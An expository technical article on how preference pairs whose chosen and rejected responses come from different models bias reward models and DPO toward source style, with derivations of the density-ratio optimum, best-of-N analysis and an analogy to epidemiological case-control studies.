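# Bias from chosen and rejected responses that come from different sources in alignment datasets

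## How preference pairs are built and how models learn from them

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns from example answers how to respond to requests. Many developers then tune it on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training on many pairs shifts the model towards text like the chosen responses and away from text like the rejected ones. In many alignment datasets, the two responses come from different sources. A source can be a particular model, a model given a particular instruction, or a person.

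In an invented but typical pair, the prompt asks why bread dough rises. A strong model explains in 150 words that yeast ferments sugars in the flour and gives off carbon dioxide, which a mesh of gluten holds in. Its answer has a bold heading, three bullet points and a closing offer to explain more. A weak model says in two plain sentences that yeast makes gas and the gas puffs up the dough. This is a source-labelled pair, meaning the dataset builder puts the first answer in the chosen column because the strong model wrote it, without comparing the two texts.

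A human reader would probably prefer the first answer because it explains the gluten. But the chosen text is also longer, has bullets and ends with an offer, so a model trained only on the two texts and the label could learn to prefer any of those features instead. Thousands more pairs may not help if the strong model nearly always explains more and nearly always uses bullets. Pairs in which the weak model explained better could help separate these features, but the builder has wrongly labelled the strong model's answer as chosen in those pairs too.

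### From labels to rewards

Most preference training rests on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the form that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give it, every response has a score, and the gap between two scores fixes the odds that one response beats the other:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

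Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, $\succ$ means "beats", and $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

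Nobody observes $r$, so developers fit it. They take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights $\phi$ of this reward model to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the dataset, $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in $D$. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when both responses get equal rewards, 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 3, and 3.05 when it is lower by 3. The formula includes the two responses and which one was chosen, but not the reason for the choice, so it treats a label from a careful expert the same as a label based on the name of a model.

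In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then use the reward model to train the policy $\pi_\theta$, the language model they want to improve. Training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to increase the average reward of its responses minus a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a copy of the policy from before this training. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

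Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

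$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The DPO loss replaces $r_\phi$ in the reward-model loss with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This term is the implicit reward, which is high for a response that training has made more likely than it was under the reference model.

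Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has multiplied the probability of the chosen response by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and divided that of the rejected response by the same factor. The implied rewards are then 1 and −1, and the predicted chance that the chosen response wins is 0.88. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time), so a rise of about 5 per cent in the probability of each of 200 tokens is enough to produce a factor of this size. Small changes to habits that recur throughout a text, such as a way of laying out lists, can therefore produce a large implied reward. Some developers use a variant that divides each logarithm by the number of tokens, partly to curb a bias towards length.

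The gradient of the DPO loss pushes the probability of the chosen response $y_c$ up and that of the rejected response $y_r$ down. Each pair is weighted by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c))$, where $\hat r$ is the implied reward, so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly count most and pairs that it orders correctly by a wide margin hardly count. An easy cue can therefore keep the policy from learning a harder one. Once the policy can separate most pairs by a wide margin using bullet points alone, those pairs contribute little to learning any other differences between the responses.

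DPO is three years old and still in use. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to three advantages. DPO is cheap, it works well in areas where no program can check an answer, and it gives later reinforcement learning a good starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, supports the last point, reporting that reinforcement learning improved the models more after a DPO stage than directly after supervised fine-tuning.

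### On-policy and off-policy responses

In the recipe that Rafailov and colleagues set out, the reference model itself writes both responses to each prompt, and people then pick the better one. Such responses are on-policy, meaning that the policy wrote them. Responses by anything else, whether another model or a person, are off-policy. (Strictly, the policy changes with every training step, so even its own earlier responses go stale. Curci and colleagues accordingly call DPO an off-policy algorithm. The looser usage, which counts the starting model as the policy, is the more useful one for describing datasets.)

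Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets instead of collecting new pairs for each model. If the model that generated a dataset's responses is unavailable, they proposed fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO to bring it closer to the text it will score.

A preference pair can be off-policy without being mixed-source. This happens, for example, when one Gemma model writes both responses and a developer trains a Llama model on them. A mixed-source pair can also be partly on-policy. If the model being trained writes the rejected response and a stronger model writes the chosen one, only the rejected response is on-policy.

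### Where responses come from and who decides the label

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) sorts preference datasets into three groups, based on whether the two responses share a source and what assigns the label. In the first group, one source writes both responses and a judge, which can be a person, a reward model or a language model, compares them. In the second, two sources write the responses and a judge still compares them. In the third, two sources write the responses and a fixed ranking of the sources determines every label in advance. There is no fourth group because a ranking of sources cannot order two responses from the same source.

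Intel's orca_dpo_pairs uses source labelling. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as pairing chosen responses from GPT-4 with rejected responses from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, by the data-tool maker Argilla, gives the source of the chosen responses as GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Argilla had GPT-4 Turbo compare the two responses in all 12,859 pairs. It reports that GPT-4 Turbo reversed about 2,000 labels and called another 4,000 pairs ties, which left a little over half of the labels unchanged. This relabelling moved the dataset from one of Huang and Goyal's groups to another without changing any of the responses.

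In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models respond to each. They drew the four at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, Bard, several sizes of Llama 2 and the much weaker Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 then saw the four responses side by side and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers included large and small models from the same series because they wanted the same writing style to appear at several levels of quality, so that style would not predict the score.

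How well a judge separates preference from source depends on how evenly the wins are split between the sources, and a judge does not guarantee an even split. Huang and Goyal took one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct for each UltraFeedback prompt and let a reward model choose. About 70 per cent of the chosen responses came from Gemma, compared with the 100 per cent that source labelling would have produced by always choosing the stronger model. A judged dataset with two unequal sources therefore still partly resembles a source-labelled one, though it also contains pairs in which the weaker model wins.

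Anthropic's HH-RLHF is close to the same-source end. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. In the first portion (44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness), a single model with 52 billion parameters wrote all the responses. Later portions added responses that a preference model had selected as the best of (usually) 16 samples, and then responses from a succession of RLHF-trained models, often several at once. A pair from the late portions may therefore be mixed-source, though nearly all the models had the same size and lineage. The human judgements are also noisy, as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time.

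Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) builds preference pairs without a judge. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) mark each answer in a dataset of examples as chosen and the policy's own response to the same prompt as rejected. After each round of training, the improved policy writes new rejected responses. The paper describes the chosen texts as human writing, but in the main experiments they came from UltraChat200k, a set of dialogues produced by OpenAI's models, so the policy learned to prefer one model's text over another's. The objective rewards telling the two sources apart, and training converges when the policy's text has the same distribution as the dataset's.

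| Dataset or method | Who writes the responses | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO as first described | The reference model writes both | People |
| HH-RLHF, first portion | One 52B model writes both | Crowdworkers |
| HH-RLHF, later portions | One or two models, nearly all 52B | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | Four of 17 models per prompt | GPT-4's scores |
| orca_dpo_pairs | GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a 13B Llama model | The source |
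| SPIN | A fixed dataset, and the policy | The source |

### Why builders let the source decide

One reason to take chosen and rejected responses from different models is to save money. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-4o's judgements for the Tülu 3 preference data, a well-known open dataset, cost about $10,000. They replaced the judge with a rule that the larger of two models from the same family writes the chosen response. Both models were small, but the trained model still improved. Applying the rule costs nothing, however many prompts there are.

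Curci and colleagues also list known weaknesses of language-model judges, which are swayed by length, formatting, and resemblance to their own writing. Argilla's figures come from a GPT-4 model judging texts by closely related models, so this last weakness may have led it to leave more labels unchanged than an impartial reader would have.

Source labels are right on average. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller model will sometimes write the better response, but treat this as noise that doesn't prevent training from working. Current models are also trained on pairs labeled by source. *Olmo 3* describes the pairs for its DPO stage as high-contrast, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the chosen responses originally came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a fiftyfold difference in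 size. The Olmo developers also used judged pairs and, according to Curci and colleagues, found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

Errors in source labels always favour the stronger source, because its response is always marked as chosen. A tired crowdworker's errors, by contrast, may have no consistent direction. The case for source labels is therefore weakest when it treats their errors as noise.

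### Quality, source style, or both

A reward learned from such a dataset may track the quality of an answer, the style of its source, or a blend of the two. Source style means features of a text that reveal who wrote it without making it a better answer. The distinction is clear enough to use, although which features count as style depends on the prompt. For example, numbered steps improve a recipe but not a condolence letter.

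Curci and colleagues make the question measurable. They separate features that a policy should learn to prefer, such as correctness and safety, from features to which it should stay indifferent, such as length and formatting. For a feature $f$ that a text either has or lacks, they ask how often $f$ alone would identify the chosen response, with a coin toss when both texts have it or neither does:

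$$\text{Acc}_f = P(\text{only } y_c \text{ has } f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{both or neither have } f)$$

A dataset is clean with respect to a feature $f$ if predicting the chosen response from $f$ alone has an accuracy of one half. Suppose the chosen responses come from a strong model that uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses, and the rejected ones come from a weak model that uses them in 30 per cent, independently of the strong model. Only the chosen response has bullets in 56 per cent of pairs, and the two responses match in 38 per cent. Picking the response with bullets, and guessing at random when the two match, therefore has an accuracy of 0.56 + 0.38/2 = 0.75.

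If GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts on orca_dpo_pairs were all correct, a perfect judge of quality that tossed a coin for ties would reproduce about 69 per cent of the original labels. A detector that only recognised the source would reproduce all of them and have a lower loss. Pukdee and colleagues' analysis implies that the best-fitting reward for source-labelled pairs measures how much more likely a text is under one source than under the other.

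The two rewards can still look alike on the training pairs, because the stronger source usually does write the better answer. An example from Chen and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell them apart from the model's outputs. The prompt asks how commuters in Southampton mostly travel. The chosen response opens with a disclaimer that it lacks access to current data, then names buses. The rejected response, from the untrained policy, gives exact percentages that it may well have made up. After one round of SPIN, the policy opens with a disclaimer and gives no percentages. It may have learned not to invent figures, or it may have learned a stock phrase of OpenAI's models. Either would produce the same answer on this prompt.

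## What is learned when the source of a response decides its label

The training loss is easier to analyse than a policy's answers. When the source of each response decides its label, the loss has an exact minimum, and the reward at that minimum classifies responses by source.

### The best-fitting reward

Let $p_+(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chosen source writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_-(y \mid x)$ the same for the rejected source. Suppose that each source writes without seeing the other's response, so that the two texts are independent given the prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the reward with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss is then

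$$r^*(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt alone. The fraction is a density ratio, the probability of a text under one source divided by its probability under another.

The proof is short. Fix a prompt and two texts, $a$ and $b$, and imagine an unlimited dataset. Some pairs in it consist of exactly these two texts. Text $a$ is the chosen one with probability proportional to $p_+(a)\,p_-(b)$, and text $b$ with probability proportional to $p_+(b)\,p_-(a)$. The odds in favour of $a$ are therefore

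$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(b)\,p_-(a)} = \frac{p_+(a)/p_-(a)}{p_+(b)/p_-(b)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model predicts odds of $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$ that $a$ is chosen over $b$, and the loss on these pairs is lowest when the predicted odds equal the real odds. Taking logarithms gives $r(a) - r(b) = \log\frac{p_+(a)}{p_-(a)} - \log\frac{p_+(b)}{p_-(b)}$. This holds for every pair of texts that the dataset compares, so $r$ is determined up to a constant for each prompt.

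Chen and colleagues had already proved the same formula for SPIN in 2024. They also showed that the loss can go no lower than $\log 2$ minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pairs in their labelled order and the same pairs swapped. Here $\log 2$, about 0.69, is the loss when the rewards are equal, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A very low loss on source-labelled pairs is thus a sign that the two sources are easy to tell apart, but it is not evidence that the reward measures quality.

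Bayes' rule gives the formula a plainer reading. Toss a fair coin to pick one of the two sources, and let that source answer the prompt. Given the text, the probability that the chosen source wrote it is

$$P(\text{chosen source} \mid x,y) = \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_+(y \mid x) + p_-(y \mid x)}$$

and the logarithm of the corresponding odds is $\log (p_+/p_-)$. An unfair coin would only add a constant. So the optimal reward is the log-odds that a text came from the chosen source. Quality enters the formula only as far as it helps to identify the author.

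Statisticians have long used this kind of classifier in noise-contrastive estimation, where a model learns the distribution of real data by learning to tell it from artificial noise. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analyse a version in which the model must rank one real item above several noise items. With a single noise item, their objective has the form of the Bradley-Terry loss, and the rejected response corresponds to the noise. They prove that this ranking version recovers the right distribution even when the normalising constant varies from prompt to prompt, while a version that classifies each item separately can fail in that case. The free term $c(x)$ reflects the same property.

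Ma and Collins know the noise distribution because they chose it, and they correct for it in the score, which leaves the distribution of the real data. An ordinary reward model has no such correction, so features typical of the rejected source still lower the reward. If the weak model overuses a phrase, a text containing that phrase gets a lower reward even if nothing is wrong with it.

Some researchers use such ratios deliberately. *Dr. SoW* (2024) proposes using the density ratio of a strong model over a weak one as a reward for labelling preference data, to reduce the need for human annotation. It builds on earlier work that used the ratio of a model after DPO to the same model before DPO. Two versions of one model probably share most of their style, so their ratio mainly reflects what DPO changed. A ratio between two companies' models also includes every difference in the writing style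 each company prefers.

### Quality and style inside the ratio

Suppose that two things describe a response, its quality $q$ and its style $s$, and that the sources differ in nothing else. If quality and style are independent within each source, the probabilities multiply and the reward splits into a sum:

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(q \mid x)}{p_-(q \mid x)} + \log\frac{p_+(s \mid x)}{p_-(s \mid x)} + c(x)$$

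The second term vanishes only if both sources use each style equally often.

For a worked case, let quality mean that the answer is correct and let style mean that it contains a list. The chosen source is correct 70 per cent of the time and uses a list in 60 per cent of its texts. For the rejected source, the figures are 50 and 30 per cent. With $c(x)$ set to zero, the optimal rewards are:

| | With a list | Without a list |
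|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.03 | −0.22 |
| Wrong answer | 0.18 | −1.07 |

A wrong answer with a list gets a higher reward than a correct answer without one. The gap of 0.41 corresponds to a predicted 60 per cent chance that the wrong answer is the chosen one. The prediction is accurate on this dataset, because the strong model wrote the wrong answer in 60 per cent of such pairs. More data of the same kind would therefore support the same prediction.

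The weight of each feature depends on how well it distinguishes the two sources. The odds of a list are 3.5 times as high in chosen texts as in rejected ones (0.6/0.4 against 0.3/0.7), while the odds of a correct answer are only 2.3 times as high. These numbers stay the same even if readers care a great deal about correctness and not at all about lists. This also distorts the quality term, because a dangerous error that both models make equally often gets zero weight, and a fault more common in the stronger model gets a positive reward.

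Quality and style are seldom independent in real texts, since a longer answer usually includes more information. The quality and style terms can still be separated, because any joint probability factors into $p(q \mid x)\,p(s \mid q, x)$, but the style term now depends on quality. It becomes $\log \frac{p_+(s \mid q,x)}{p_-(s \mid q,x)}$, which is zero if the two sources write in the same style at each level of quality. A strong model can therefore use more lists overall without biasing the reward, as long as its answers have as many lists as the weak model's answers of the same quality.

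### What DPO does with the ratio

The same result fixes the optimum of DPO. Putting $r^*$ into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO subtracts the rejected source's log-probability from the chosen source's, multiplies the difference by $1/\beta$, and adds the result to the reference model's log-probability. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*. For any two texts, the optimal policy's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the $1/\beta$ power of the odds of preference in the data.

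Whether that sum is a good idea depends on the reference model. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), a Bayesian reading of DPO, finds the log-ratio form of the reward optimal when the preference data encode the difference between the reference policy and the target policy. Source-labelled pairs encode the difference between their two sources, which is the same difference only if the reference model is itself the rejected source. Otherwise, DPO applies a correction to the reference model that fits the rejected source instead.

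Return to the lists, and let the reference model use them in 30 per cent of its texts, like the rejected source. Its odds of a list are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If lists are independent of everything else in the text, the optimal policy multiplies these odds by $3.5^{1/\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | Texts with a list at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.28 | 36% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 60% |
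| 0.5 | 12.25 | 84% |
| 0.1 | about 276,000 | 99.999% |

With $\beta = 1$, the policy matches the chosen source exactly. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, only about one in 118,000 of the policy's texts lacks a list, compared with 40 per cent of the chosen source's texts. Even $\beta = 1$ does not always prevent this exaggeration. If the reference model had already used lists as often as the chosen source, the policy would have used them in 84 per cent of its texts instead of 60 per cent.

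The same arithmetic applies to correctness. Starting from 50 per cent, the policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would be correct 99.98 per cent of the time, so in this idealised case favouring lists does not make correct answers less frequent, and both features go to the extreme. However, a policy can favour correct answers only if it can distinguish them from incorrect ones, which is harder than detecting a list.

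Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) tested a closely related formula in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*. Their labels come from a simulated annotator who compares the two items, so the annotator's preference distribution replaces the density ratio used here. They used DPO to tune a small model of a single numeric variable, with $\beta$ at 1, 4 and 16, and the result matched the predicted curve each time. This supports the algebra, but they did not test $\beta$ below 1, where the formula predicts strong amplification.

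SPIN offers a look at that range. Its rejected source and its reference model are both the current policy $p_t$, and its chosen source is a fixed dataset with distribution $p_{\text{data}}$. Chen and colleagues derive the update $p_{t+1} \propto p_t\,(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)^{1/\beta}$, with $\lambda$ as their name for $\beta$. Once the policy matches the dataset, the ratio is 1 for every text and the update changes nothing, which is why SPIN stops there. A line of algebra shows how it would approach that point:

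$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{p_{\text{data}}} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big)\log\frac{p_t}{p_{\text{data}}} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the gap closes in one round, and with $\beta = 5$ it shrinks by a fifth per round. With $\beta = 0.1$ the gap is multiplied by −9 each round, so a policy with too few lists would alternate between too many and too few, by a larger margin each time.

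These wild swings in the policy did not happen. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for the first three rounds and 5 for the last, and their average benchmark score rose by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points in successive rounds. Benchmark scores measure a text distribution only indirectly, but swings that large would surely have shown up in them. The most likely explanation is that each round of training ended well before reaching its optimum.

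### Why real training ends somewhere else

Short training is part of the reason. Each SPIN round made two passes over the data, at a peak learning rate of 0.0000005 or less. To reach the list optimum at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy would have to multiply the odds of a list by 276,000, and so few small updates may achieve only a fraction of that increase. Kim and colleagues likewise note that training often misses the optimum, which they attribute to limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation. They also show that a family of losses has the same optimum as DPO and differs only in how strongly each pair affects the weight updates. Switching between these losses can therefore change how close training gets to the optimum, but it can't remove style from the target.

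The formula treats every prompt separately, so if neither source ever puts a list in a condolence letter, the optimal policy won't either. But a real policy uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to use lists in recipes and instructions can also make it use them in condolence letters, which makes it worse than the optimal policy in this respect.

The theorem also assumes a model flexible enough to represent the density ratio. Pukdee and colleagues show that a less flexible model learns the reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The list example suggests which features such a model would keep. The best possible reward lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.570. A model that could detect only lists would reach 0.605, about 70 per cent of the available improvement, while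 one that could detect only correct answers would reach 0.652. Lists are also far easier to detect than correct answers.

Real datasets also violate the assumption of unlimited data. Nearly every text occurs once, either as chosen or as rejected, and a large model can memorise which. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO's optimum is undefined when the data supply too few constraints, and that its penalty for drifting from the reference model then fails. Estimating a density ratio is difficult even for methods designed to do it. According to *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), an alignment method that optimises the ratio directly is unstable in practice because its gradients spike.

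How much can be learned from limited data depends on which texts are compared. Pukdee and colleagues use the term "connectivity" for, roughly, how well the training comparisons determine the reward differences that matter in the test. In a synthetic experiment with 16 items and a known reward, they varied the rejected items from very bad to very good. Both extremes gave low connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. Using a very weak model as the source of rejected responses resembles the "very bad" extreme. Such pairs contain plenty of information about how strong-model text differs from weak-model text, but probably little about which of two good answers is better, which is what matters once the policy has improved.

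Of the theorem's premises, source-labelled data best satisfy the one that the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Pukdee and colleagues note that this holds by design when separate "good" and "bad" generators answer the same prompt. It fails when a builder makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, or discards pairs after looking at both texts. Pooling can also break it. If GPT-4 responses are chosen over a small model's in one part of a dataset, and human responses are chosen over GPT-4's in another, each part may fit the theorem while the whole does not.

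When independence fails in a way that no reward can represent, some reward still fits best under the loss, but it can describe the data poorly. Pukdee and colleagues built a synthetic example in which the best-fitting reward was the same with and without such a violation. After 131,072 training pairs, the model came about equally close to that reward in both cases, but its predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 0.066 with the violation and 0.028 without it.

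Dumoulin and colleagues simulate two annotators, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee, in a dataset that doesn't record who made which choice. The model that best fits the pooled choices learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wants. A reward fitted to several pairs of sources at once could be a similar compromise.

### Best-of-N pairs from a single source

Pairs from one source can avoid the style term. In best-of-N sampling, one model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and a judge marks the best one as chosen. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze what a reward model learns from such data in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. They assume that the judge follows a fixed underlying reward without error or ties. They begin with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent sample from the same model. The theorem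 then applies, with the best-of-N distribution as $p_+$ and the model's ordinary distribution, $P_{\text{base}}$, as $p_-$.

Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random response from the model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $N$ responses is $y$ if all $N$ score no higher than $y$ and at least one of them is $y$ itself, which has probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$. The difference between $F(y)$ and $F^-(y)$ is just $P_{\text{base}}(y)$, so dividing by it leaves

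$$\frac{P_{\text{best-of-}N}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} F(y)^{N-1-j}\,F^-(y)^{j} \;\approx\; N\,F(y)^{N-1}$$

The approximation holds when no single text has much probability, which is true of most responses longer than a few words. Under this approximation, the ratio depends on $y$ only through $F(y)$, its rank among the model's responses. The optimal reward is then $(N-1)\log F(y)$ plus a constant, which orders all texts exactly as the underlying reward does. With $N = 4$, the optimal reward for a response at the 90th percentile exceeds that for one at the median by $3 \log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 1.76.

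Style that has no bearing on the underlying reward therefore cancels. If the model puts lists in 30 per cent of its responses and the judge doesn't care, then 30 per cent of the chosen responses have lists as well. The odds ratio is 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the DPO optimum leaves the rate of lists alone even at $\beta = 0.1$. (A judge who likes lists makes them part of the reward, and then nothing cancels.)

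Dataset builders rarely draw a fresh response to reject, since they already have $N - 1$ unused candidates. They reject either a random one of these or the worst. The chosen and rejected responses then come from the same candidate set and are no longer independent, because the chosen one always has the higher reward. A fresh sample would beat the best of $N$ with probability $1/(N+1)$, which is a third for $N = 2$ and about 6 per cent for $N = 16$. These occasional reversals keep the optimal reward finite. Without them, the better response is always the chosen one. No finite gap in reward predicts a probability of 1, so a model with unbounded rewards can always lower the loss by widening the gaps.

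The labels in these practical variants still depend only on which response has the higher reward, so irrelevant lists don't help predict them. But because the responses come from a shared candidate set, the learned reward no longer exactly matches the target from the independent case. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the rewards are bounded, it approaches that target as $N$ grows. The bound on the mean squared difference in reward gaps falls in proportion to $1/(N-1)$ when the builder rejects a random candidate, and exponentially in $N$ when the builder rejects the worst. The guarantee is weakest for the most common design, which has two responses and one comparison.

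A larger $N$ widens the gaps in reward, which makes each pair more informative, but it also concentrates the chosen responses at the top of the range, so middling responses seldom win a comparison. In a test with UltraFeedback prompts and responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ produced a reward model as accurate as the one trained on 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. The $N = 2$ set needed four times as many labels but half as many generated responses.

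The source of the responses still matters in a single-source dataset, because $F$ measures rank among the source model's own outputs. The gap in reward between two texts grows with the share of the model's responses that fall between them in quality. When Pukdee and colleagues trained a reward model for safety, adding more low-scoring responses to the candidate sets improved its accuracy, and adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. They attribute this to the mediocre responses, which fall between harmful and acceptable ones and so widen the reward gap that matters most for safety.

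## Preference pairs as a case-control study

A preference dataset sorts texts into two columns, and a model trained on it learns whatever distinguishes the columns. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, have long worked with data like this. In a case-control study, they recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls), then compare the two groups' past exposures. A textbook from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, contrasts this with a cohort study, in which researchers record healthy people's exposures and then wait to see who falls ill. The wait can be very long if the disease is rare.

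No published work seems to explicitly apply the epidemiologists' results to preference data, but nearly every step of the mathematics carries over. It shows when a reward is correct despite how dataset builders select responses, and how large the error is otherwise.

### The odds ratio

Shakeri, Kamangar and colleagues (2012), in *Is Opium a Real Risk Factor for Esophageal Cancer*, report on a study in Golestan, a province in northeastern Iran. In its main phase, the researchers compared 300 patients who had cancer of the oesophagus with 571 people of the same age and sex from the patients' neighbourhoods:

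| | Had used opium | Had never used it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients (cases) | 90 | 210 |
| Neighbours (controls) | 106 | 465 |

Of the 196 opium users in the table, 90 had cancer, or 46 per cent. This percentage doesn't measure the danger of opium, because it depends on how many neighbours the researchers chose to interview. If they had interviewed ten times as many neighbours, with the same rate of opium use, it would have been 8 per cent.

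The odds ratio doesn't have this problem. The odds of opium use are 90/210, or 0.43, among the patients and 106/465, or 0.23, among the neighbours, so the odds ratio is 1.88. Ten times as many neighbours would multiply both 106 and 465 by ten and leave the odds ratio unchanged.

A doctor would rather know the odds of cancer given opium use than the reverse, but the odds ratio is the same either way, since 90/106 divided by 210/465 is also 1.88. *Retrospective-prospective symmetry in the likelihood and Bayesian analysis of case-control studies* (Byrne and Dawid, 2012) proves this for any outcome and any set of exposures. A case-control study can therefore estimate an association that would otherwise require a cohort study.

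According to *Jerome Cornfield's Contributions to Epidemiology*, the statistician Jerome Cornfield developed the odds ratio from a case-control study as an estimate of relative risk, the factor by which an exposure multiplies the chance of disease. The estimate works when the disease is rare, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 almost equals odds of 1 to 999. Good answers are not rare, so the odds ratio from preference data should not be interpreted as a relative risk.

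### Why logistic regression still works

Researchers use logistic regression to study several exposures at once. It models the odds that a person with features $z$ has the disease as $e^{a + b\cdot z}$, where $a$ is the intercept and $b$ is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Raising $e$ to the power of a slope gives the odds ratio for that feature.

Suppose the researchers recruit a fraction $s_1$ of all people with the disease and a fraction $s_0$ of all people without it. Among the recruits, the odds of being a case are

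$$\frac{P(\text{case} \mid z, \text{recruited})}{P(\text{control} \mid z, \text{recruited})} = \frac{s_1}{s_0}\,e^{a + b\cdot z} = e^{\,a + \log(s_1/s_0) + b\cdot z}$$

Case-control sampling leaves the slopes unchanged and shifts only the intercept, by the logarithm of the ratio of sampling rates. Recruiting every case and one healthy person in 1,000 raises the intercept by 6.9.

Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, proved that researchers can analyse case-control data with ordinary logistic regression, as if they had followed healthy people forward in time, and still get correct odds ratios and margins of error in large samples. This is surprising because the regression treats disease as the random outcome, although the researchers fixed the number of cases and left only the exposures to chance. Bunea and Barbu (2009), in *Dimension Reduction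 and Variable Selection in Case Control Studies*, extended this result to regressions that penalise large coefficients, including those with more candidate features than people. Reward models have far more parameters than training pairs, so they are closer to that setting than to a regression on a few exposures.

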